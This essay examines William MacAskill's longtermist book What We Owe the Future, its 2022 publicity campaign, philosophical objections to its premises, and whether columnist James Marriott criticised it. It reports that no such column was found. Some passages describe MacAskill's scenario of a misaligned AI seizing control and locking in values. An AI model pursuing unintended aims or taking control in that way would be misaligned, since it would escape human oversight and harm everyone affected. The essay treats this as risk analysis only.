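# James Marriott on William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future and longtermism

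## The book, its publicity campaign and Marriott's columns

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. It defends longtermism, the view that a key moral priority of our time is to change the long-term future for the better. The book received unusual publicity for a work of moral philosophy, including a magazine cover, a long profile in the *New Yorker* and about twenty podcasts, nearly all within two months. The attention brought both admirers and critics. James Marriott, a columnist at *The Times* of London, was reportedly one of the critics. His columns reportedly disputed longtermist reasoning about future people and about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), including risks from AI. They are also said to have objected to the confidence and intellectual style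 of the movement behind the book.

That account is unconfirmed. Searches of *The Times*'s website, the newspaper database PressReader and the Effective Altruism Forum, by name and by topic, found no column by Marriott on MacAskill, longtermism or effective altruism, or any excerpt from one. The archive of Marriott's newsletter, which the searches did not cover, is probably the best place to look for a mention of one, since he mentions his latest *Times* column there. Until one is found, nobody can fairly credit him with a particular argument about the book. Other critics did make these objections in print.

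### From global poverty to the far future

MacAskill worked on charitable giving before he turned to the far future. Lewis-Kraus (2022), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, traces the change in his life to an undergraduate seminar at Cambridge, where at eighteen he first encountered "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". In this 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to relieve suffering abroad. MacAskill later founded Giving What We Can with Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. Its members pledge part of their income to charity. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work.

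Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, grew out of these projects. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), it went from a small Oxford undertaking to one of the largest philanthropic movements in the world in about a decade, and directed billions of dollars to global health and poverty, biosecurity and animal welfare. People who work on global health help patients who are already ill, whereas much of biosecurity is about a pandemic that has not happened and may never happen. It is hard for a movement committed to doing the most good to ignore the far future once "others" includes people who are not born yet. By 2022, the standfirst of the *New Yorker* profile described a movement that had set out to help the global poor and whose followers now fretted about runaway AI.

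### The argument in three steps

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, the philosopher Michael Plant reports the book's basic premises as being that future people count, that there could be lots of them, and that we can make their lives go better. MacAskill says that he does not think any of this is "particularly controversial", then that taking it seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Both remarks can be true, because each premise is mild on its own and the revolutionary conclusion comes from combining them.

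MacAskill's first premise is that people who will live in the future matter morally as much as people alive today. This extends Singer's argument about distance from space to time. If a child's suffering matters no less for being in another country, it is hard to see why it should matter less for being in another century. The premise leaves open whether it is good for there to be more people. MacAskill takes up that question later in the book. It belongs to population ethics, which asks whether and how it matters that more or fewer people come to exist. He argues that the absence of people who would have had sufficiently good lives is a moral loss, so humanity's early extinction would be an enormous tragedy over and above the deaths of those alive at the time. A reader can accept the first premise and still reject this view, as several philosophers do.

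The second premise is that far more people could live in the future than are alive now. The subtitle of the British edition is *A Million-Year View*, and in an essay on the book's theme MacAskill writes that humanity could in theory last for "millions of centuries on Earth alone". If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for eighty years, about a hundred million would be born each year. Over a million years that comes to roughly a hundred trillion people, or more than twelve thousand for each person now alive. The argument depends little on the exact figure, as long as it is much larger than the present population. MacAskill is describing what could happen, not forecasting that it will.

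He opens the book with a thought experiment that makes the same point without the arithmetic. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) begins by retelling it. In it, you live the life of every human being in order of birth, starting in Africa 300,000 years ago. Each time you die, you come back as the next person, up to the present and into the future. Someone who expected to live all these lives would presumably care a lot about the ones still to come, and would disapprove of a generation that gambled with them.

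The argument also needs its third premise, because if nothing we do now has a predictable effect on people a thousand years away, their numbers and moral standing make no difference to how we should act. MacAskill concedes in the same essay that when he first began thinking about longtermism, his biggest reservation was whether we can actually do anything for future generations, even if they matter. He replies in the book that the future could turn out very well or very badly, and that people alive now have some influence over which, perhaps more than almost anyone who will ever live, because technology and society are changing so fast.

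"Some influence" can be very small and still matter a lot, because longtermists usually reason by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By the rough estimate above, an action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a hundred million future lives in expectation. At this step, many readers who had been following in agreement no longer agree.

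### Two routes to a better future

MacAskill sees two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make sure civilisation survives, which increases the amount of future life. The other is to change civilisation's trajectory, which makes that life better for as long as it lasts.

On survival, MacAskill considers extinction, collapse and stagnation. He thinks the gravest extinction threats are engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. He is more optimistic about collapse. After considering nuclear war, extreme climate change and the exhaustion of fossil fuels, he concludes that civilisation is resilient and would probably recover. He thinks stagnation could plausibly last for hundreds or thousands of years, and he worries that a civilisation stuck at a dangerous level of technology stays exposed to catastrophe for longer and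 may emerge with worse values than it had before.

The trajectory route is mostly about values. MacAskill argues that the modern world's moral outlook is largely an accident of history. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks may not have been inevitable, morally or economically. If history ran again, he thinks, the world might have kept slavery. This is hopeful, because people can still influence values that could easily have turned out differently. But he also describes the frightening possibility of value lock-in, an event after which a single value system persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could bring this about, since whoever controlled it might be able to entrench their own values more or less permanently. AI is therefore relevant to both routes, as a possible cause of extinction and of a permanently bad future.

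MacAskill's practical advice is milder than his premises might suggest. For problems that are fairly well understood, such as pandemics and climate change, he recommends research and advocacy that look good on almost any view. For AI and war between great powers, which are much less well understood, he recommends learning more and keeping options open. He thinks an individual's choice of career matters most by far, and that donations do much more good than changes in what people buy.

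### The campaign

Much of the coverage appeared before the book. The *New York Times* ran "The Case for Longtermism", an essay MacAskill had adapted from the book, on 5 August 2022. The *New Yorker* put its profile of him online on 8 August, Ezra Klein's podcast interview followed on 9 August, and *TIME* published Naina Bajekal's article about MacAskill and effective altruism on 10 August. *Foreign Affairs* carried another essay by MacAskill, "The Beginning of History", on 11 August, and he also wrote one for the BBC. The *Media* page of MacAskill's website lists the print dates as 15 August for the profile and 22 August for the *TIME* cover. Basic Books published the American edition on 16 August. According to a reviewer in Giving What We Can's *What We Owe The Future* (2022), the date for the United Kingdom, where Oneworld was the publisher, was 1 September.

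An admirer of MacAskill's kept a list of the book's media coverage. The first version, *Will MacAskill Media for WWOTF*, appeared around the end of August and listed 16 podcasts, 18 articles and 6 other items. By 23 September, *What We Owe The Future updated media list* (2022) listed 21 podcasts, 32 articles and 8 other items. Six of the 32 articles are essays by MacAskill, one of them co-written, and a seventh is an extract from the book. The rest are interviews, profiles and reviews, and some of the reviews are hostile.

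Commentators agree that the publicity was extensive and that people worked to bring it about. The same admirer congratulated MacAskill "and his team" on a "superb and exhaustive job" of promotion. Commentators disagree about the campaign's purpose.

Scott Alexander joked about the campaign on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which has a large following among the rationalists. This community formed largely online, tries to reason by explicit probabilities and correct for bias, and overlaps with effective altruism. His *Book Review* starts from the premise that a book is mainly an excuse for a public relations campaign. An author with a book coming out can hire a publicist to approach talk shows and journalists who would otherwise have no reason to take an interest in a philosopher. The text might as well be filler, since the book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz", and by that standard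 MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". If Alexander is right that publishers launch any ambitious book this way, the burst of coverage in August tells us little about longtermism in particular.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of longtermism, thought the coverage was part of a deliberate effort. In *Selling longtermism* (2022), published in Salon on 10 September, Torres called it "Phase Two". Longtermists had spent the first phase gaining influence behind the scenes, Torres argued, and were now selling the idea to the general public to build a movement. Torres had some evidence for this. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, rated building effective altruism as one of its highest priorities, and an article in *UN Dispatch* said that longtermism was gaining ground around the United Nations. But the two phases are Torres's own construction. Any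 movement that openly wants to grow will welcome a successful book, and a capable publicist and a sympathetic press could have produced much the same coverage without a two-stage plan. Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, also wrote of a "media blitz", before the book was even out, but was more cautious about it. Karpf did not object to longtermism as a thought experiment, but noted that it had taken on the trappings of a social movement, one popular with rich technologists such as Elon Musk, and wanted people to ask who was promoting it.

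Torres also argued in *Salon*, according to the media list's compiler, that longtermists were presenting a moderate form of their view for the sake of public relations. When a reader added another attack by Torres to the list, someone replied that one can certainly make longtermism look bad by combining all the wildest things people have said in its name, and that this showed MacAskill's wisdom in keeping to an "inclusive and commonsensical approach". Torres and this supporter both think that MacAskill chose the milder version for a general audience, though Torres considers it concealment and the supporter considers it good judgement. The definition at the start of the book fits that reading, since it makes the long-term future *a* key moral priority and leaves open whether anything else ranks as high. An author may defend a weaker claim because it is the one he is confident of, so choosing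 the milder version is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

### Marriott's own subjects

Marriott's best-known work is about reading. In 2025 he published an essay in his newsletter, *Cultural Capital*, on what he called the dawn of the post-literate society. A year later it had more than 21,000 likes, according to Rushton (2026) in *Reading James Marriott’s The New Dark Ages*. Marriott expanded the essay into a short book, *The New Dark Ages*, which the Bodley Head published in Britain in 2026. The American edition, Penguin Random House's *The New Dark Ages*, sells for $26, and the publisher bills it as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller. The Irish Times, in the headline of its review, *James Marriott’s The New Dark Ages* (2026), called the book a lucid and well-written antidote for a distracted public.

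Its thesis is that smartphones and short videos are killing the habit of reading, and that much else will be lost as a result. Gottlieb (2026), in *Zombie iPocalypse*, quotes Marriott's claim that "the literate foundations on which liberal democracy rests are crumbling", and objects that things are rarely quite as bad as Marriott makes out. Rushton, by contrast, praises Marriott for not trying to look too far into the future when there is enough to worry about in the present, and is grateful for a rest from vague speculation about the long-term impact of AI. Both reviewers are probably right. Marriott makes large claims about the fate of civilisation, but they concern a decline that he believes is already under way and that a sceptic can check against evidence about how people read now. This is far from a million-year view, but it doesn't show what he thinks of MacAskill's book.

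The newsletter has the same range. One issue, *Declining fertility optimism, architecture is getting better, the politicisation of the humanities*, mentions a *Times* column from that week on the crisis of the universities, then moves on to British architecture, the scholar of oral cultures Walter Ong and Samuel Johnson's *Rasselas*. Two of the items touch on longtermist themes, and Marriott handles both on a human timescale. On population, he recommends an argument by Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* that people worry too much about falling birth rates, because a society with more pensioners also has fewer children to support. On AI, he thinks that machine prose has improved immensely within a few months and is often very hard to tell from human work, and he finds the social effects of a possible wave of unemployment alarming. The issue does not mention extinction. However, a single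 issue written years after MacAskill's book came out is no guide to what Marriott thought in 2022.

The supporter's media list helps a little in working out when Marriott might have written about the book. It includes pieces from the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, the *Financial Times*, the *Economist* and the *Times Literary Supplement*, but nothing by Marriott or from *The Times*. This is only weak evidence against a column in August or September, since the compiler had missed an attack in *Salon* until a reader pointed it out. The list stops on 23 September, so it would not include a column from later that autumn, when the British press was still covering longtermism. *Prospect* ran its review on 6 October, and the New Statesman (2022) published a critical essay in November.

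## The case for protecting future people, and the objections to it

Oliver Burkeman, who reviewed the book for the *Guardian* in August 2022, reported the claim that 99.5% of all human experience may still lie ahead. The figure conveys the case for longtermism more vividly than the three premises do, and it follows from assumptions that look modest.

A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. Humans have been around for roughly 300,000, so a typical span would give us another 700,000. If the population fell to a tenth of its present size, or 0.8 billion, and stayed there, 560 trillion years of human life would still be to come. About 100 billion people have already lived. Nobody knows how long they lived on average, but a great many died as children, so thirty years is a fair assumption, and it gives 3 trillion years of life in the past. On these assumptions, 99.5% of all the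 years of human life are in the future.

The guesses about the past make little difference. MacAskill's BBC essay, excerpted in Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), estimates that 118 billion people have already lived, which lowers the future's share only to 99.4%. Doubling the average past life to sixty years gives 98.9%. The assumption that humanity has 700,000 years left matters much more. If we have only 7,000, the share falls to about 65%. The typical mammal is also an odd guide to how long we will last, since no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or vaccines. The calculation shows how much life there would be if we lasted as long as an ordinary species, but it is not evidence that we will.

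### How a tiny probability outweighs a million lives

The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review for the *Boston Review*, uses similar numbers to show where expected-value reasoning leads. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present population, there will be 8 trillion more people. Cutting the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001%, or one in a million, would then save 8 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as saving a million lives today. Even a cut of one in eight million would match saving the million. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a larger figure from the book, 50 quadrillion more people if humanity lasts another 500 million years at today's population. With that many, the break-even point falls to one in fifty billion, a change in risk too small for anyone to measure.

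If only people now alive count, the same cut saves 8,000 of them in expectation, and saving a million is clearly better. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much the lives of people who don't exist yet count. If bringing about a happy life is worth a hundredth as much as saving one, Setiya's 8 million becomes 80,000, and saving a million people now is again better. The result also depends on future lives being good on balance, which MacAskill believes but can support only with speculative arguments.

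A less obvious premise is that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets past the present danger. Suppose instead that every century carries a 10% chance of extinction. Humanity would then last about another thousand years on average, and Setiya's 8 trillion people would become 8 billion. A one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk would save only about 8,000 future lives in expectation. Longtermists who put extinction first therefore need our time to be unusually dangerous and later times to be much safer, because a high risk that lasts would shorten the future they are trying to protect.

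Another objection is to relying on tiny probabilities at all. Philosophers call an argument Pascalian when it relies on a prize so large that it outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Alexander thinks MacAskill's case isn't Pascalian, because the chance of affecting the far future is more like 1% than 0.000001%. He does not derive the 1%, and it can only be the chance for a whole movement. If ten thousand people together lower the risk by 1%, each has contributed one in a million on average. This doesn't defeat MacAskill's case, since voters in a large election are in much the same position and many of them vote for good reasons. But an individual choosing a career still has to rely on a very small probability.

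Effective altruists can respect rights and still face this problem, so it doesn't arise only for utilitarians, who believe we must always maximise total well-being. Once effective altruists have decided to give a tenth of their income to help strangers, they have to choose which strangers, and far more of them will live in the future than are alive now. Utilitarianism has a harsher implication. Setiya points out that if killing a million people would lower the risk by the same amount, utilitarianism implies that we should kill them.

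Plant objects that MacAskill's three premises do not add up to a "key priority". Philosophers matter, there could be many of them and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The expected-value argument is the natural way to fill this gap, because future people, unlike philosophers, could account for 99.5% of human life. But if that reasoning is sound, the long-term future is close to being the only priority, and MacAskill claims only that it is one of the key priorities.

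### Does it matter that happy people come to exist?

Setiya mainly objects to the value longtermists place on extra lives. He asks readers to compare world peace, the death of 99% of the world's population, and human extinction. Many people would see the biggest gap between peace and the death of the 99%. Longtermists see it between the death of the 99% and extinction, because after extinction the trillions of people who might have followed will never be born. Setiya defends the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating an extra happy person does not in itself make the world better or worse. If that is right, he writes, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". On this view, we should still care about how people's lives go once they exist and about the deaths extinction would involve, but the absence of trillions of future people would not in itself make extinction worse.

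City Journal's reviewer replies by asking how adding something good, and nothing bad, could fail to be an improvement. But the reviewer is assuming the point in dispute, since Setiya thinks we should welcome a person's existence once that person is here but denies that the world was worse without them.

Plant reaches a similar conclusion by questioning the comparison between distance in time and distance in space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future are hypothetical, since our actions help decide whether they will exist. Plant doubts that we can benefit or harm someone who may never exist. He thinks "hypothetical people count" would have been a more accurate first premise, and that readers might have been sceptical of it.

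Longtermists have a good answer to part of this. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops glass on a path where a child may later cut herself. In a variation that Alexander quotes, the hiker returns ten years later, sees a child cut herself, and asks how old she is. She is eight, so she was hypothetical when the glass broke, and the hiker is absurdly relieved. The story shows that we can wrong people who do not exist when we act. But a defender of neutrality can agree, because the hiker harmed someone who did come to exist. The supposed loss in extinction is that happy people are never born, and the story involves no such loss, so it supports MacAskill's first premise but not his view of extinction.

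Plant also raises the non-identity problem. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes who is born. If a policy leads to Bob existing instead of Angela, it has not made Angela's life better, and on a common view it has not benefited Bob either, since existing is not better for him than never existing. Plant concludes that, in one sense, we are powerless to help people in the far future. By the same reasoning, if a government buried nuclear waste in containers that would crack in ten thousand years, and its policy also changed who was born, the resulting cancers would leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people would still call the policy wrong. MacAskill can explain why, because he ranks outcomes by how well people's lives go in them, whoever those people are.

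His argument against neutrality itself begins with a child whose illness would make her whole life agony. Having that child seems wrong. If the illness were made gradually milder, at some point having the child would be morally neutral. But having a healthy child is better than having one with even a mild illness, so having the healthy child must be better than neutral, and therefore good. A defender of neutrality can avoid this conclusion by saying that a range of lives, rather than a single point, is neutral. One life in the range can then be better than another, even though adding either makes the world neither better nor worse.

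In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, the philosopher Katie Steele (2022) shows a problem with this escape. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4, and a third person is added at 1. According to neutrality, this doesn't make the world worse. Suppose welfare is then evened out so that all three people are at 3. Total welfare rises from 8 to 9 and the inequality disappears, so this is an improvement. The final world therefore cannot be worse than the original, even though one of the first two people has fallen from 4 to 3 and the other has gained nothing. Adding the third person has in effect cancelled out the loss. Adding people can cancel out gains in the same way, so neutrality may be unable to rank world peace above extinction, although Setiya assumes that most of us do. Steele thinks that some version of neutrality may still be defensible. One way out is to deny that ethics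 is mainly about ranking whole worlds, but this means rejecting much more than one of MacAskill's premises.

MacAskill's position also has a problem. On the total view, which is close to his, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. Alexander starts with 5 billion people at a happiness level of 100, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding another 5 billion at 80 seems harmless if nobody is made worse off. Levelling everyone to 95 then raises the average and makes things fairer. Repeating these steps leads to a trillion people at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, even though each step seems like an improvement. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill accepts that it is unintuitive, but he and 28 other philosophers stated publicly that a theory's implying it is not a decisive reason to reject the theory.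 Alexander prefers the original 5 billion, and says he will drop any axioms that force him to choose otherwise.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Puzzles for Everyone*, replies to Setiya that every view in population ethics has some implication that is very hard to accept, so pointing to one cannot refute a view unless there is a better alternative. He also thinks that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality. This seems right, but it helps longtermists less than it may appear to, because some intermediate views hold that adding a happy life has value, but much less than saving an existing person does. On those views, the strength of the case for longtermism depends on the size of that discount and the number of future people. MacAskill's position in population ethics is therefore respectable, but more controversial than he claimed.

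Much of longtermism would still hold if MacAskill were wrong on this point. He grants in the book that someone who accepts neutrality would care more about making the future good than about making it long. Most of the case for preventing a permanent tyranny would remain, because the people living under it would exist and suffer.

Arif Ahmed (2022), a Cambridge philosopher who taught MacAskill logic as an undergraduate, doubts that argument can settle any of this. In an essay for *UnHerd*, he follows David Hume in holding that neither mathematics nor evidence can determine how much anyone should care about anything. He holds that our concern comes from sympathy, which is strongest for those near us. This objection to longtermism is too broad, because it would equally excuse someone who cared nothing for poor children abroad, whom many of MacAskill's critics think we should help first.

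### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Ahmed also objects that everything we do may have momentous consequences in 500 years, and that we cannot say what they will be. For example, a driver who runs a red light may miss a fly he would otherwise have hit, and one of the fly's several million descendants may bring a pandemic to Europe. This objection would hold even if future people counted as much as people alive today.

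This is not much of a problem for the driver, because stopping at the light is as likely to cause a distant pandemic as running it, so he can ignore both possibilities. The worry is more serious for deliberate attempts to help, which can backfire in ways that do not cancel out. For example, according to Alexander, MacAskill plays down bioweapons somewhat in the book because al-Qaeda apparently started a bioweapons programme after reading alarming articles about such weapons in the Western press. If so, the warnings helped to create the danger within years rather than millennia.

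Ahmed then asks whether we would be better off if the monks and barons of 1215 had worked on the problems they expected us to have, such as how to control serfs on the Moon. They produced Magna Carta by focusing ruthlessly on the present. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a senior officer has a hundred police to control a crowd. Each can watch the whole crowd and run to any trouble, or watch one sector and ignore the rest. If the police are short-sighted and slow, watching sectors may work better for everyone. Likewise, each generation may do best by looking after itself, its children and its grandchildren.

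This argument is persuasive about serfs on the Moon, but extinction is different. The barons could not have guessed what we would need, yet if they had somehow been able to end humanity, we would certainly want them to have refrained. To prevent extinction, people need to foresee a danger in their own lifetimes, not what their descendants will do in the centuries that follow. But officers who watched only their own sector would also try to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone in the sector. Ahmed's analogy therefore doesn't undermine the case for preventing extinction, but it removes much of the need for longtermism to justify it.

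His objection is stronger against the other route, changing values. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, but Plant thinks it would probably have happened eventually without the early campaigners. Even if they brought it forward by 300 years, which Plant thinks generous, that is 0.03% of a million years. Alexander is also unsure that slavery would have lasted into our own time without them. MacAskill could answer that our age is different because AI may soon fix values in place. Plant thinks this is special pleading, and notes that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the hinge of history.

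MacAskill admits that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve the present day would have had little idea what to do. He compares longtermism to an expedition into unknown country, for which one packs things that are useful almost anywhere. He therefore recommends robustly good actions on problems such as pandemics, but on AI and great-power war he recommends learning more while keeping options open. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, thinks the book is at its best when it acknowledges how little we know, and stresses its advice to leave later generations free to judge for themselves.

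That seems a sensible way to act under ignorance. It also makes longtermism less revolutionary. Plant observes that we already have reasons to prevent pandemics and wars, so if longtermists stick to what looks good now, their priorities will not differ much from everyone else's. City Journal's reviewer replies more boldly that if the future matters more, a slim hope of improving it is better than a strong hope of improving things now. But this works only if we know that our efforts are more likely to help than to harm. If an action is equally likely to do either, the trillions of people it might affect give us no reason to take it.

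### AI and the charge of speculation

MacAskill thinks values may soon become fixed, mainly because of AI. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it cools. A dictator might keep values fixed by using advanced AI to run a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow, or a misaligned AI might take control itself. Alexander explains that MacAskill treats an AI takeover separately from other routes to extinction because the AI would still exist afterwards. Civilisation might continue without humans, under aims that no human chose. MacAskill's tentative advice is to develop AI safety as a research field, so that people are better placed to act later.

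Ahmed mentions a colleague who calls the takeover scenario "Attack of the Killer Toasters". The joke dismisses such scenarios as speculation, a criticism still made today. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

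Ball's charge counts against the longtermists only if the mistaken predictions mostly exaggerated how fast AI would advance. Someone who expected a breakthrough in 2040 and saw it in 2025 was also wrong, but that mistake would not reassure anyone worried about AI. Working in the industry may bias people towards exaggeration, since companies profit from excitement, but it also gives them an early look at what the systems can do. AI has certainly advanced fast since MacAskill's book appeared.

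However, fast progress in AI does not by itself show that extinction is likely. In 2022 Alexander cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2052. Someone who accepted this estimate and thought such AI had a 2% chance of causing extinction would put the overall risk at 1%. If rapid progress convinced them that transformative AI was certain to arrive by 2052, their estimate would rise to 2%. It would go higher only if they also came to think that such AI was more dangerous. Rapid progress may give them some reason to think so, since it leaves less time for safety research, but they would still need evidence that AI systems will have aims their makers did not intend, that safeguards will fail to stop them, and that the result will be extinction.

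The charge of speculation has more force on those questions. People can observe AI systems improving, but they can't check a forecast of human extinction against past cases, because there are none. That is a reason to be very uncertain, and to doubt confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. MacAskill's advice to learn more before acting suits this uncertainty, but it assumes that there is time to learn, and faster AI progress leaves less of it.

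None of this requires looking a million years ahead. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that if the shorter forecasts were right, misaligned AI might kill his younger readers. By 2023 the release of GPT-4 had persuaded Plant, who is not a longtermist, that advanced AI was "a very present concern".

### Marriott's remarks on AI since 2024

Marriott's remarks on AI have been about art and work. In *James Marriott on why human art matters in the age of AI*, Marriott (2024) argues that art connects people to one another, and that machine art could offer only an "uncanny simulacrum" of that connection. In a 2026 newsletter issue, he called AI writing immensely improved and passed on a story about a romance novelist who had used AI to produce more than 200 books in a year and sold around 50,000 copies. He also described a podcast on which a journalist's colleagues couldn't really tell his column from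 a machine's. Marriott found this depressing, and thought it strange that people now talk less about the threat to writers than they used to.

The two positions are compatible. A reader who wants contact with another mind loses something when a machine writes the column, even if the reader can't tell. Marriott now thinks the machines are better, and he dates the improvement to the few months before he wrote. He had also begun to worry about people other than writers. He linked the prospect of AI unemployment to research by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* on early deaths in English-speaking countries, where joblessness and isolation seem to contribute to many deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide.

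## Confidence, rationalist style and the reaction in the press

Many other critics shared Marriott's reported dislike of the movement's certainty and manner of reasoning. About a week after the book came out, UnHerd ran an essay about "geeky researchers" who had made their names in abstract fields such as metaphysics and then set themselves up as public ethicists. The essay argued that the ideal ethicist has social awareness, experience of life, empathy and humility, and that these researchers had none of these qualities but did have "huge intellectual confidence". Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) objected to the self-regard in the movement's name, which it compared to calling something the Better And Smarter People Movement.

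Complaints like these combine the claims that effective altruists are surer of their beliefs than the evidence allows, that they make guesses look like measurements by putting numbers on them, and that their way of thinking leaves out what people learn from literature, history and family life. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

### Overconfidence

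People are overconfident if the things they call 90% likely happen much less than 90% of the time. The best evidence would be a long list of their forecasts, scored after the event, but nobody can score claims about the year 3000. An assured manner is poor evidence of overconfidence, since someone can say very firmly that a thing has a 1% chance of happening. One effective altruist who commented under the UnHerd essay did not feel assured, writing "I rarely feel effective" and wishing the movement's name "didn't sound so confident".

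MacAskill's advice to keep options open and learn more fits his uncertainty about the future. He was less cautious about his philosophy, which is more controversial than he acknowledged.

The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* has a better example of overconfidence, on climate change. MacAskill considers a world that has burned 300 years' worth of fossil fuels and warmed by 7 to 9.5 degrees, and finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilizational collapse". He adds that most conflict researchers think climate change matters less to war than state capacity and economic growth do. But those researchers have studied a world only a degree or so warmer than it used to be, so their findings are a weak guide to one that is eight degrees warmer and short of food. MacAskill does seem overconfident about humanity's resilience here, which is surprising because his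 movement is better known for predicting doom.

The same reviewer wished MacAskill had made more use of "moral cluelessness", some longtermists' term for the uncertainty involved in trying to steer the future.

### Guesses with numbers attached

MacAskill judges how much a change matters in the long run by its significance (how much better it makes the world while it lasts), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). Baggini illustrates contingency with energy and forests in *Save the Children's Children*, a review for the *Literary Review*. Renewable power is so efficient that the world will almost certainly switch to it eventually, whereas the loss of huge areas of rainforest is far from inevitable. A campaigner may therefore make more difference by protecting forests than by promoting renewables.

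The questions are a sensible checklist when used like this, but putting a number on each answer and multiplying them can compound the errors. If each of the three guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be a thousand times too high or too low. One can test for false precision by varying the guesses within a plausible range and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

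Some longtermist calculations use far more extreme numbers. The New Republic cites Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who developed the concept of existential risk, as saying that if there is a 1% chance that quadrillions of people will exist, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be "worth one hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That result doesn't follow from those figures, because a 1% chance of a quadrillion people is ten trillion people in expectation, and so small a cut in risk would save about a ten-millionth of one life. The stated result would require roughly 10^42 people. Bostrom's own estimates of the future population are far above quadrillions, so the reviewer probably made the error.

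Presumably the mistake reached print because hardly anyone has a feel for numbers of this size, which supports the complaint about false precision. But the example also helps the longtermists. Because the claim came with figures, anyone can find the error with simple arithmetic. Someone who calls human extinction "unlikely" is also guessing, and the implications of that guess are much harder to check.

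### What calculation leaves out

Baggini, who finds MacAskill's approach "disconcertingly Olympian", turns the complaint about style into an argument. He says that all lives have equal value, but it doesn't follow that each of us must treat them equally. To him, a parent who gives their own child no more love and care than other children is a moral monster. MacAskill spends about a page on special relationships and says that they "do not change the upshot of my argument", but Baggini argues that they do.

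Even if people owe a neighbour a thousand times as much as a stranger, this makes little difference in a calculation with trillions of future strangers, so MacAskill is right on his own terms. But parents think that much of their time and money is not available for doing the most good, which is different from giving their child a larger weight in the calculation. If they are right, attachment limits how much longtermism can require of anyone, though it doesn't determine how people should spend whatever they have set aside for strangers.

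*Strange beliefs rush in to fill political vacuum* (2022), a press column in the Church Times, objects to replacing moral judgement with calculation, partly because a machine has no character for its choices to affect. The columnist then retells a story by Alice Goodman, a parish priest. A student rang her wanting to talk on the day she was moving house, and she put him off until the next day. He killed himself before they could meet, and she still carries the guilt. Her decision was reasonable given what she knew, yet most people would understand the guilt and might think less of someone who felt none. An estimate of expected value can be used to judge her decision, but it explains little about her guilt or how people see it.

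The New Republic's reviewer makes a similar complaint with a historical example. MacAskill admires Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery with what the reviewer calls guerrilla theatre. The reviewer imagines MacAskill advising Lay to tone it down and find an internship at a think tank. MacAskill also praises the English suffragettes, who smashed shop windows and set fires, but he advises his own readers not to promote their ideas aggressively to people they love. The joke is fair, because careful estimates seem to have played little part in the moral changes he most admires. However, we remember zealots more kindly when they turned out to be right, and plenty of others were just as furious on behalf of causes that we have forgotten or now regret.

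Marriott's background would suit this group of critics. He worked in the rare book trade before joining *The Times*, according to Penguin Random House's *James Marriott*, and his interviewer in Cherwell's *'We're hurtling into a new era'* (2026) called him "more into Keats than clickbait". This suggests where his sympathies lie but doesn't show what he argued.

Longtermism could be correct even if everything these critics say about longtermists is true, since someone who doesn't appreciate poetry may still be right about pandemics. Style matters more when an argument rests on intuitions about imaginary cases, as much of population ethics does, because people with similar training and tastes may share the same blind spots. But MacAskill's book contains more than arithmetic, and he opens it by asking readers to imagine living every human life in turn.

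### How far to follow the argument

Some critics assume that anyone who reasons like MacAskill must accept whatever that reasoning implies. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a version of this with MacAskill in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. Cowen compared moral philosophy to a "train to crazy town" and asked at which stop we should get off.

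The New Republic's reviewer follows the longtermist argument to its conclusion by quoting other longtermists. Nick Beckstead wrote in a 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries drive innovation. Hilary Greaves, who wrote the 2021 paper "The Case for Strong Longtermism" with MacAskill, has acknowledged that longtermist reasoning weighs against transferring resources to the global poor.

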